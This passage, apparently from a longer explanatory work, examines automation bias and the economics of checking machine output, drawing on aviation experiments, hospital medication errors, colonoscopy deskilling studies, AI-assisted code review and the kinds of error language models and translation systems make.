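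In the 1999 paper, the students with the aid did better over the whole task, but those without it did better on the unannounced events. The abstract's statement that people without automation outperformed those with it is true of those events. The table shows average numbers of correct responses, and the figure of "about 6" comes from subtracting the other events from the total.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
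|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 it did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave wrong advice | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid therefore cut total errors by about 31%, from 16.3 to 11.3. But more than half of the remaining errors were on the 12 events where the aid failed, and students without it handled nearly all of those events correctly. The aid prevented about 11 errors on ordinary events and added about six on these 12, so total harm would rise if an added error did more than about 1.8 times as much damage as a prevented one.

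### Whether people trust the machine too much

Skitka's explanation is mostly about effort. In an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), she said people like to take short cuts. She and her colleagues also suggest people try less hard when they share a job, even with a computer, and treat the computer as an authority. The experiment gives some support to the idea about sharing, because students who felt the aid had taken over part of their responsibility missed more events and followed more wrong advice.

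The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, so "blind faith" describes their attitude poorly. On average, they thought that it announced about 81% of events and gave correct advice about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" partly for this reason. They argue that several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and that the usual remedies, training and new procedures, do not address all of them.

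The aid did not free enough attention to improve the students' joystick tracking. They reported as much effort as the other group and missed events that the other group caught. This weakens the case for their strategy, which is that the joystick task needed constant attention, and a student who could not watch everything did better overall by listening to the aid.

The students had little at stake and only brief training, but professional pilots make similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights on which the crew-alert display showed a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

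Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights and may have found part of the explanation. When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signs that had not been there. A pilot who expects the temperature to rise in a real fire may later be sure of having seen it rise. The error is then hard to learn from, because the pilot remembers the other instruments agreeing with the fire message. For the same reason, asking people whether they checked is a poor way to find out.

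Making the pilots answerable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

### Noticing and going ahead anyway

A person can also notice that something is wrong and still accept it. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Canada* (2016) describes a selection error at a hospital. A doctor handwrote an order for 300 mg of Dilantin, a seizure drug. A pharmacy staff member typed "DIL", was interrupted, and then ordered 300 mg of diltiazem, which lowers blood pressure. A ward nurse had copied the doctor's order correctly into the patient's medication record. Another nurse, collecting the evening's drugs, saw that the record and the dispensing cabinet's display disagreed, and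 decided that the display was right. The patient's blood pressure and heart rate fell sharply.

In the other case, a doctor who did not usually prescribe insulin saw "U-100" in a patient's papers and ordered 100 units, mistaking the strength of the preparation, 100 units per millilitre, for the dose. The dose surprised the nurse, but when she scanned the patient's wristband and the drug and looked at the electronic record, everything matched, so she gave the injection. Still uneasy, she checked the patient's earlier records and found that his usual dose was 10 units. Quick treatment with glucose prevented serious harm.

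In this case, the dose was odd enough to attract attention, but the nurse checked it against information that depended on the same order. A barcode scan can show that the right patient is getting the drug ordered, but not that the order was sensible. A false confirmation occurs when a wrong result agrees with evidence that looks separate but isn't. The captain of EK407 had such a confirmation when his take-off speeds matched a flight plan with values copied from the same laptop.

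Patient Safety Solutions says a nurse would once have checked the records before giving such a dose. It offers no counts to support this, and nurses working from paper orders gave wrong doses too. Still, the case shows how a machine check can replace a better one. Without the scanner, the surprised nurse might have gone straight to the older records, which showed the usual dose.

### A wrong rate that matched the label

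On 31 July 2006, a 43-year-old woman at a cancer centre in Alberta received chemotherapy that included 5,250 mg of fluorouracil. A portable pump was meant to deliver the drug over four days but delivered it in about four hours. There was no antidote, and she died on 22 August. The following account comes from *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007), by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada (ISMP Canada), a non-profit that investigates medication errors.

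The order gave the total dose in milligrams and the number of days, but the pump needed a rate in millilitres per hour. To get this, the nurse had to divide the dose by the number of days, by 24 hours, and by the concentration of the drug:

5,250 mg ÷ 4 ÷ 24 ÷ 45.57 mg per mL = 1.2 mL per hour.

The nurse left out the division by 24 and got 28.8. The computer's calculator worked correctly, as the phone did in the caffeine experiment. The nurse then looked at the label on the drug bag and saw 28.8.

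The label prominently showed the rate for 24 hours, 28.8 mL, followed by the hourly rate in brackets. Leaving out the division by 24 gives exactly the daily rate, so this mistake always produces a number that is on the label. If the nurse had forgotten to divide by the four days instead, the result would have been 4.8, which matches neither rate.

A match is good evidence only if a wrong result would be unlikely to match. Suppose that one calculated rate in 100 is wrong. If wrong rates matched the label only by chance, say one time in 1,000, a matching rate would be wrong about once in 100,000. But if every wrong rate came from forgetting the 24 hours, they would all match, and a matching rate would still be wrong once in 100, so the nurse would have learned nothing by comparing.

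The rate of 28.8 mL per hour did not look odd either. It was normal for other infusions in the clinic, and the nurse was new to the unit and had never given a four-day infusion of fluorouracil. An estimate would have exposed the error, because the bag held about 130 mL and at roughly 30 mL per hour would be empty in a little over four hours. The pump could have made this estimate easy by showing how long the infusion would last, but it displayed only the values that the nurse had entered. It also had no dose limit. The nurse explained the pump to the patient and asked her to come back in four days.

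ISMP Canada tested the same kind of pump and label with five participants. One entered 28.8 mL per hour. When an assistant playing the second nurse asked whether the rate was right, the participant said it was. The tester then asked whether 28.8 mL per hour made sense for 130 mL over four days, and she again said yes. Another participant typed 28.8 and corrected it, explaining later that the 24-hour figure was the first rate she saw. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but seeing the error again in such a small test makes it hard to blame on one nurse's carelessness. Dobish, Greenall and Hyland (2007), in *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident*, add that ISMP Canada found seven similar earlier cases in which the patient died.

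### When two checks are not independent

In Alberta, a second nurse, who was on the way to another task, checked the rate. The nurse could not find a calculator and worked it out partly mentally and partly on a scrap of paper, then confirmed the setting and locked the pump.

Two checks are independent if a mistake in one makes a mistake in the other no more likely. Suppose each nurse misses one wrong rate in ten. If their checks are independent, both will miss one in 100. If *p* is the chance that each nurse misses a wrong rate and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

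*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both checks miss an error is 5.5 in 100. The second check therefore catches a little under half of what the first one missed, instead of the nine tenths it would catch with no correlation. With a correlation of 1, the second check adds nothing.

ISMP Canada concluded that the check in Alberta was "not truly independent". The second nurse checked a pump that already showed 28.8, and could have worked towards that number without meaning to. The second nurse also had the same label that had misled the first. Both had to do the same series of divisions, so the second may have left out the same step. Writing down the calculation might have revealed a missing step, but the procedure did not require either nurse to do so.

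People may also check less carefully because they know somebody else is checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a later experiment with 144 students, who did the flying task alone or in pairs. The students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, whether they worked alone or not. If one person misses 31% of events and two people watch independently, both should miss about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. The pairs missed about three times that many, and they were no better than single students at resisting wrong advice.

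The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a second checker alone. But it is realistic for a checker to have other work, as the second nurse did. Telling students that they must verify the aid's advice made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the average number of times students followed wrong advice from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. It did not reduce missed events, perhaps because there was no message to make students suspicious when the aid missed something.

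An independent check had caught a different error for the same patient a few days earlier. A pharmacist had miscalculated the volume of drug to put in the bag while reviewing the fluorouracil order. When a technician entered the order into the pharmacy's computer, the computer calculated a different volume. The technician noticed the difference, and they found the mistake. Nobody had to sense that a number looked odd, because the technician had two separate calculations to compare.

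After the death, the centre took the 24-hour rate off the label. It also had patients stay for an hour after the infusion began, so that a nurse could check the order and the pump a third time. At 28.8 mL per hour, the patient would already have received a full day's dose by then, but the check would have prevented her from receiving the other three days' doses.

An observer later watched two nurses at the clinic set up a fluorouracil pump. The first worked through the figures on the label with a calculator, then copied the hourly rate from it, and the second compared the pump with the same label. This check would catch a mistyped rate, but if the label itself were wrong, the pump would still match it and the second nurse would have another false confirmation. Dobish and colleagues report that the Alberta Cancer Board decided to switch to elastomeric pumps for fluorouracil, which squeeze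 the drug out of a balloon at a fixed rate. No one has to calculate or type in a rate, but someone still has to choose a pump with the right rate.

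## Why people check less as machines improve

After the death in Alberta, the cancer centre had a nurse check every fluorouracil pump again an hour into the infusion. Each check takes up the nurse's time whether or not the pump is wrong. If the pumps were almost never wrong, the centre might reasonably drop the check.

People constantly make choices like this, mostly without doing any arithmetic. Writing out the arithmetic shows how a better machine can lead people to check less, which can leave more errors in the finished work.

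### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss if the error survives and *c* the cost of checking. On average a check prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check costs $1 and finds 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs $1,000. If the machine gets 0.2% of outputs wrong, checking an output prevents an average loss of $1.60, so the check is worth doing. It misses one error in five, which leaves 0.04% of outputs wrong. The average cost per output is $1.40, made up of $1 for the check and $0.40 for the errors it misses.

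Suppose a surviving error costs 1,000 units, and a check costs 1 unit and catches 80% of errors. When a machine gets 0.2% of outputs wrong, a check prevents an average loss of 1.6 units, so people check. When a better machine gets only 0.1% wrong, a check prevents an average loss of 0.8 units, which is less than the check costs, so people stop checking. Surviving errors then rise 2.5 times, from 0.04% to 0.1% of outputs, although the machine makes half as many errors. The average cost per output, including checks and errors, still falls from 1.4 to 1.0 units.

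| Machine's error rate | Does checking pay? | Surviving errors | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Yes | 0.04% | 1.4 |
| 0.13% | Yes | 0.026% | 1.26 |
| 0.1% | No | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 0.04% | No | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| 0.02% | No | 0.02% | 0.2 |

The turning point is an error rate of *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*), or 0.125%. When people stop checking there, surviving errors increase fivefold, because the check had been catching four out of five. Dropping a check that catches 95% of errors would multiply them by 20. The rise is temporary if the machine keeps improving. Once its error rate is below 0.04%, fewer errors survive without checking than survived with checking when the rate was 0.2%.

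People can also switch to a quicker check instead of stopping altogether. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models AI agents that pass work to one another. In this mathematical model, a more thorough check is worthwhile only if the additional errors it catches would cost at least as much as the additional checking. Suppose a quick glance costs 0.1 and finds 30% of errors. At an error rate of 0.2%, the full check prevents 1.0 more in losses than the glance and costs 0.9 more, so it is still the better choice. At 0.1%, it prevents only 0.5 more, so a sensible person switches to the glance, which leaves 0.07% of outputs wrong.

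Experienced programmers seem to do something similar. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic tests of separate parts of a program. Whether the time saved is worth the risk depends on how many errors the tests miss.

### Who bears the loss

If the person who checks also pays for the errors that get through, it is efficient to stop checking when the error rate is 0.1%. That person saves more on checks than the additional errors cost, and nobody else is worse off.

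When other people bear most of the loss from an error, the checker stops checking too early. Suppose a machine gets 1% of outputs wrong, and each error causes a loss of 1,000, of which the checker bears 100. If a check costs 1 and catches 80% of errors, it saves the checker only 0.8 on average, so the checker skips it. But the check would have reduced everyone's combined loss by an average of 8. The total cost per item, including any check, is 10 without the check and 3 with it.

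If ten people read a report and each would lose 100 from an error in it, none of them has enough at stake to check it alone, although a single check on behalf of all ten would be well worth making. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes a related waste in science, where an author sets out an argument once but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

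In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around this problem. They argue that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of checking the result can't fall as fast because it depends on human time. More and more work then becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm may still gain by using unchecked output because others bear much of the risk. The paper's proposed remedies include liability rules that would make firms pay for rare, large losses, which would raise the checker's share of *L*.

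Catalini and colleagues offer a theory rather than measurements, and their assumption about the cost of verifying does not hold everywhere. For example, the dose limits in infusion pumps check every entry while taking almost no human time. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can solve the problem by checking other AI, because two systems may have the same blind spots, which would make their errors correlated, like those of the two nurses in Alberta.

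An employer can encourage workers to check by paying a bonus for each correct item, but the same bonus has less effect as the machine improves. With the costs used above, checking is worthwhile only if the bonus exceeds 625 at an error rate of 0.2%, or 12,500 at 0.01%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives a general proof that pay based on accuracy stops sustaining human effort as AI becomes more accurate. It proposes basing pay on audits, which can sustain some effort at a finite cost however accurate the AI is.

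An audit might keep people checking by planting errors. If the employer puts a known error into 1% of items and pays 125 or a little more for each one found, checking is worthwhile for the checker even if the machine makes no mistakes. The planted errors have to look real, though, and somebody has to remove them all before they do harm.

### Costlier errors and unknown error rates

The example so far assumes that every surviving error costs 1,000. But if a better machine mainly removes small errors, the average cost of those that remain goes up. Suppose that at the old error rate of 0.2%, half of the errors cost 100 and half cost 1,900, so the average is 1,000. The better machine removes only the errors that cost 100. Its error rate falls to 0.1%, but a check now prevents an average loss of 1.52, which is still more than the check costs.

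Someone who knows the error rate has fallen but still assumes a loss of 1,000 will stop checking. The cost per item then rises from 1.4 to 1.9, even though the machine has improved. If checking had continued, the cost would have fallen slightly, to 1.38. A cheap check that finds only large errors, such as a dose limit, can prevent much of this increase.

People also seldom know the error rate, *p*. Suppose somebody checks 500 outputs and finds nothing wrong. If the true rate is 0.2%, which is high enough to make checking worthwhile, there is still a 45% chance of this result. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the turning point of 0.125%, the checker would need to find nothing wrong in about 3,000 outputs in a row. Most people will probably relax long before that, and once they stop checking, they also stop collecting evidence about the error rate.

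People may overestimate or underestimate a machine's reliability. The students in the flying experiment thought their monitoring aid was less reliable than it was, but still missed events it failed to announce. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how such misjudgements affect how much effort people make, and so whether a more capable AI improves the joint result.

Checking can also affect the error rate. In a long hypothetical chain of calculations, each step uses the previous result and introduces a new error 1% of the time. A check on the incoming result finds 80% of errors. According to a formula in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, the share of wrong results settles at about 1.25%. If a wrong result costs 100 at each step and a check costs 1, any single check prevents a loss of only about 0.99 at its own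 step. That is slightly less than the check costs, so it looks like a waste.

The results that reach each step are mostly right only because earlier steps checked the results they received. If every step dropped its check, about 40% of results would be wrong after 50 steps. Checking would become worthwhile again once more than 1.26% of results were wrong, but nobody would be able to see the share rise.

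### Attention when failures are rare

In the model, a human checker always finds the same share of errors. Wiener and Curry thought this share might depend on how often the equipment fails. Operators of very unreliable equipment expect trouble and get good at handling it. When equipment is very reliable, they have little to detect. Wiener and Curry suspected that equipment somewhere in between could be "quite insidious", because it seems highly reliable but still fails.

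Invented figures show how the middle could be the worst place to be:

| Equipment | Failures per 1,000 hours | Share the operator notices | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| Fairly reliable | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| Very reliable | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |

Missed failures increase as the equipment improves only if the share that goes unnoticed grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. Between the first two rows, failures fall to a fifth, but the unnoticed share grows sixfold, from 10% to 60%. Wiener and Curry called the idea plausible and listed it as a question for research. The flying experiment doesn't test it, because all the students' aids were equally reliable.

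Two cases show how completely a crew can stop watching a machine that usually works. On a clear night in December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami were trying to find out why a landing-gear light had not come on. The autopilot was supposed to hold the aircraft at 2,000 feet, but it disengaged, and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. An altitude alert sounded, and a radar operator who had seen the descent asked the crew an ambiguous question. The crew noticed nothing and flew into the ground. In the other case, the autopilot of a Boeing 707 disengaged at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered.

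Wiener and Curry observed that autopilots fail "gracefully", without a jolt that would make anyone look up. They left open whether artificial signals would keep operators alert. Planted errors might do this for people who review documents.

### Skills that people stop using

A person who no longer does a task may also become worse at checking it. Wiener and Curry reported that airline instructors noticed a loss of skill in pilots who used automatic equipment heavily. One training manager had doubled the en-route training for first officers who moved to an older aircraft after eight or nine months on a highly automated one, though he blamed complacency. Many crew members regularly switched off the autopilot to stay in practice. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited a loss of flying skill.

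Colonoscopy allows a more direct test. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they search. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the software was introduced, a trial's random schedule determined which days it was active. The study compares examinations without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months after.

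The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but advanced adenomas are too rare for that to be very reassuring.

Critics pointed to other changes. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

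Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the increase in patients. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The patients may therefore have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture. This is more plausible because even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had previously achieved without it. Perhaps these patients had fewer adenomas, or perhaps the doctors were searching so much less carefully that the software could not make up for it.

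In a published letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but interpret it as "skill reallocation". By this they mean that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply printed alongside, Budzyń and colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

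A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting effect from a period of working with AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
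| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but this apparent effect disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. Three of the doctors who had found fewer polyps did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the period with AI than before it, a difference that chance could explain. The confidence interval extends to a 24% fall, still smaller than the 31% estimated in Poland.

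The two studies measured slightly different things. If a doctor began to miss adenomas smaller than 5 mm, only the Polish figures would show a decline. The Norwegian clinics also removed the software completely, while the Polish doctors still used it on some days and may have kept expecting its help on the others.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a third study, in which Okumura and colleagues found no decline at a single centre over three years. Their team included the software's developers. The editorial attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, which can't be right, because every doctor in the Polish study was experienced.

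The evidence for a lasting loss of skill among experienced colonoscopists is weak, but these doctors had learned to search without AI. Catalini and colleagues worry more about people who never learn to work without it. Professionals learn to judge work by first doing the routine parts themselves, so a firm that automates its junior jobs may run short of people who can check the machine. This is a theoretical prediction that would take years to test.

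### More output than people can review

Even attentive, skilled people can review only so much in a day. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of discovery with AI, shows that if verifying a candidate result takes much more effort than generating it, the pace of discovery depends mainly on how much one can verify.

Checking an output can cost far more than producing it, even when a machine does the checking. For the cheapest models in *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test set of misinformation written by AI, an article cost about 0.1 cents to write and more than 20 cents to fact-check with an AI agent. The estimate uses a more expensive model's prices for the checking and adds 2.5 cents for each web search, so a cheaper checker would narrow the gap. There is hardly any gap for some other outputs, such as images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. Catalini and colleagues note that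 AI caught on first in such cases.

Academic reviewing is an example of the harder kind. Kostakos says in *Ignore the Writing* (2026) that one author can now produce more plausible-looking manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a whole review cycle. That is an opinion rather than a count, but a software company has provided figures.

In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was merged pull requests, sets of code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025, and about 90% of them were labeled as AI-authored.

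| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (before = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing (before = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with no human review | 11 | About 99 |

The last row is an approximate figure derived from the others, and it shows that the amount of code going through without any human review grew about ninefold. People did not review less in total. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without a comment. Reviewers also had more to read, because the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

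Although code got less review, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next one or two weeks. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly.

This is evidence against the idea that quality collapses when people review less. Perhaps the automated reviews caught much of what people used to catch, or many of the old human reviews had caught little. Reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times their former level, while pull requests rose to 1.8 times. But developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the count leaves out errors that nobody has found yet. He and colleagues say that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. They also regard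 the company as an unusually favourable case because it put no limit on spending for AI tools.

They advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. A last invented example shows how much this choice matters. A team produces 10,000 items a month, of which 20 are wrong, and checks them all. It finds 16 of the errors and misses four. With AI it produces 30,000 items at half the old error rate, so 30 are wrong, but it has time to check only 15,000. If it picks these at random, it will find about 12 errors and miss 18. If it instead picks the riskiest items, and these contain 27 of the 30 errors, it will miss only about eight.

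*NOVA* similarly notes that there is no general formula for dividing a budget between generating results and verifying them, because the best division depends on how well the team can rank the results beforehand. To find out how good its ranking is, the team would have to check some of the items it had decided to skip, which also takes reviewers' time.

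## What kinds of error generative models make

A team that wants to check its riskiest items first needs to know what kinds of mistake to expect. A generative model's mistakes rarely look like a tired typist's. The model may write a page without a misspelling and still get the main figure wrong.

As with the earlier machines, such errors of content can make up a larger share of a model's errors than of a person's even if models make them no more often than people do.

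### Why the spelling is right and the date is wrong

A language model is a generative model for text. Training adjusts it to give a high probability to the words that come next in a huge collection of documents. It then generates text by repeatedly picking a likely next word or piece of a word.

A generative model that writes "The company was founded in March 1987" is more likely to get the year wrong than to misspell "founded." The training text contains "founded" many times, nearly always with the same spelling, so any other spelling gets a very low probability. The pattern of a year following a month is just as regular. But this particular company's founding year may appear in one document or in none, and other companies' founding years don't help predict it. The model therefore spreads its probability over many plausible years, and the sentence has the correct form whichever one it picks.

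Language models can "hallucinate", or produce plausible falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn.

They also show mathematically why such errors should be expected. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and the task is to tell them apart. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

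error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − *δ*.

Here *δ* is one measure of how far off the model's probabilities are, and they argue that training normally makes it small. The middle term is also small for birthdays, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. So a model that gets 10% of the test wrong will state false birthdays at least nearly 20% of the time.

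Spelling follows patterns, so a model can do very well on a spelling test, and the formula then allows it to write with almost no misspellings. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

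A model can also fail when a pattern exists but the model captures it badly. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK.

The formula applies to a model after its first stage of training, and it doesn't make false statements inevitable, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would make none. Later training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

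A model can make a false statement even when its training text contained the correct fact. *HALoGEN* (2025) sorts false statements by whether the training text contained the correct fact, a wrong or misleading version of it, or neither. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites research suggesting that a false continuation can become more probable than the true one if the correct fact is rare or if different documents word it differently.

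A model can also be wrong in areas where it is often right. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (2025) asked GPT-4o for companies' past revenues. The model gave wildly wrong figures more often for the years in which it was also more likely to be correct. It gave a figure for more of the companies in those years, so it had more chances to be right or wrong.

### Translation

Until about 2016, most translation programs were statistical. They found translations of short phrases in a large collection of existing translations and joined them together. The phrases often made sense, but they were often joined ungrammatically. Neural systems instead learn to produce whole sentences in the target language, much as today's language models do.

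*SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) compares the translation company's own English-to-French systems. The neural system was much more fluent but chose the wrong meaning of a word only slightly less often. The most noticeable errors were missing words or parts of sentences, although reviewers found about half of these omissions acceptable.

*Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) counted the words affected by each kind of error. It also included a "factored" system, a statistical system that uses grammatical information.

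| Words with an error | Statistical | Factored | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (the meaning is wrong) | 369 | 291 | 266 |
| Omissions, included in accuracy | 35 | 23 | 49 |
| Fluency (the language is wrong) | 641 | 518 | 188 |
| All errors | 1,010 | 809 | 469 |
| Accuracy errors as a share of all | 37% | 36% | 57% |

The neural column doesn't add up, since 266 and 188 make 454, not 469. With 454 as the total, the share would be 59%.

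The neural system made less than half as many errors as the plain statistical one, and most of the improvement was in fluency. It also made fewer accuracy errors, but the difference from the factored system was not statistically significant. But it made roughly twice as many omissions as the factored system, a statistically significant increase. Omissions are also hard to spot because they leave nothing on the page that could look odd.

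*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in current systems, including those based on large language models. A translation can read perfectly while it leaves something out, changes a name or reverses who did what to whom. If "The bank did not approve the loan" becomes a well-formed French sentence that says the bank approved it, only someone who compares it with the English will find the mistake.

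Fluency errors haven't disappeared, though. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) gives counts for five recent sets of translations that experts had marked for errors. In three sets, more passages contained a fluency error than an accuracy error (3,462 against 2,738 in one case). In the other two, more passages contained an accuracy error (3,354 against 1,325 in the most lopsided set). The counts treat slight and serious errors alike, so they don't show which kind did more damage.

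The move from statistical to neural translation therefore supports the claim that errors of meaning now make up a larger share of all errors, but not all recent translations have more errors of meaning than of language. These studies compare machines with one another, so they can't show whether machines distort meaning more often than human translators do.

### Code written to the same description

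For program code, researchers can compare models with people directly. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) that people had written for public projects. They gave three models the description and first line of each function and had them write the rest. They then ran static analysis on all the versions, using software to search the code for suspicious patterns without running it.

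The OpenAI model was gpt-oss-20B for C and GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), an earlier version of the study, dates the GPT-3.5 code to April 2023, so that code is weak evidence about current models.

| Share of functions with | People | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defect, Python | 55.5% | 38.7% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
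| A defect, Java | 34.3% | 35.3% | 69.9% | 27.2% |
| A defect, C | 45.9% | 42.4% | 49.3% | 46.0% |
| A security warning, Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| A security warning, Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| A security warning, C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

Code written by people ranks neither best nor worst for defects in any of the three languages. For security warnings, it does better than every model's code in Python and Java, but not in C.

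The kinds of defect differ more consistently. Human code in Java often had overly complicated logic, which is typical of old programs that many people have changed. The models' most characteristic defect was the unused parameter, where a function accepts an input it never uses. In C, unused parameters made up 8% of the warnings for human code, 12% for gpt-oss, 22% for Qwen and 32% for DeepSeek. They are often harmless, but a payment function that never used its currency parameter would treat an amount in won the same as an amount in bitcoin.

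How people and models compare also depends on what one counts. The models' functions were only about half as long, so they had fewer lines in which to go wrong. In addition, nearly half of all warnings about human Python code came from a single rule against using parts of a program that are private by convention, which experienced programmers often break on purpose. The following approximate rates, calculated from the study's totals and average lengths, show how much this matters:

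| Warnings in Python per 1,000 lines | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 118 | 95 |
| Without the rule on private parts | 62 | 92 |

Dropping one of the 350 rules used to detect defects reverses the result, so a claim that AI code has more or fewer defects than human code means little without the list of rules.

In C, the models also made different security mistakes from people. The most common weakness in human code was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. gpt-oss had 23% fewer of these, but 69% more race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations happens first, and nearly twice as many openings for an attacker to run commands on the computer. Improta and colleagues call this "a redistribution rather than an elimination of risk". That understates the improvement, because gpt-oss's code had 56% fewer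 of the warnings that the software rated most severe (5,941, compared with 13,565 for human code). Its functions were also 45% shorter, which explains only part of the difference.

Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 of the tasks that had given the earlier models the most trouble. Its Python and Java functions were close in length to those people wrote and didn't have the earlier models' clutter. Its code had about as many defects as the human code (933 against 947), and they were of much the same kinds.

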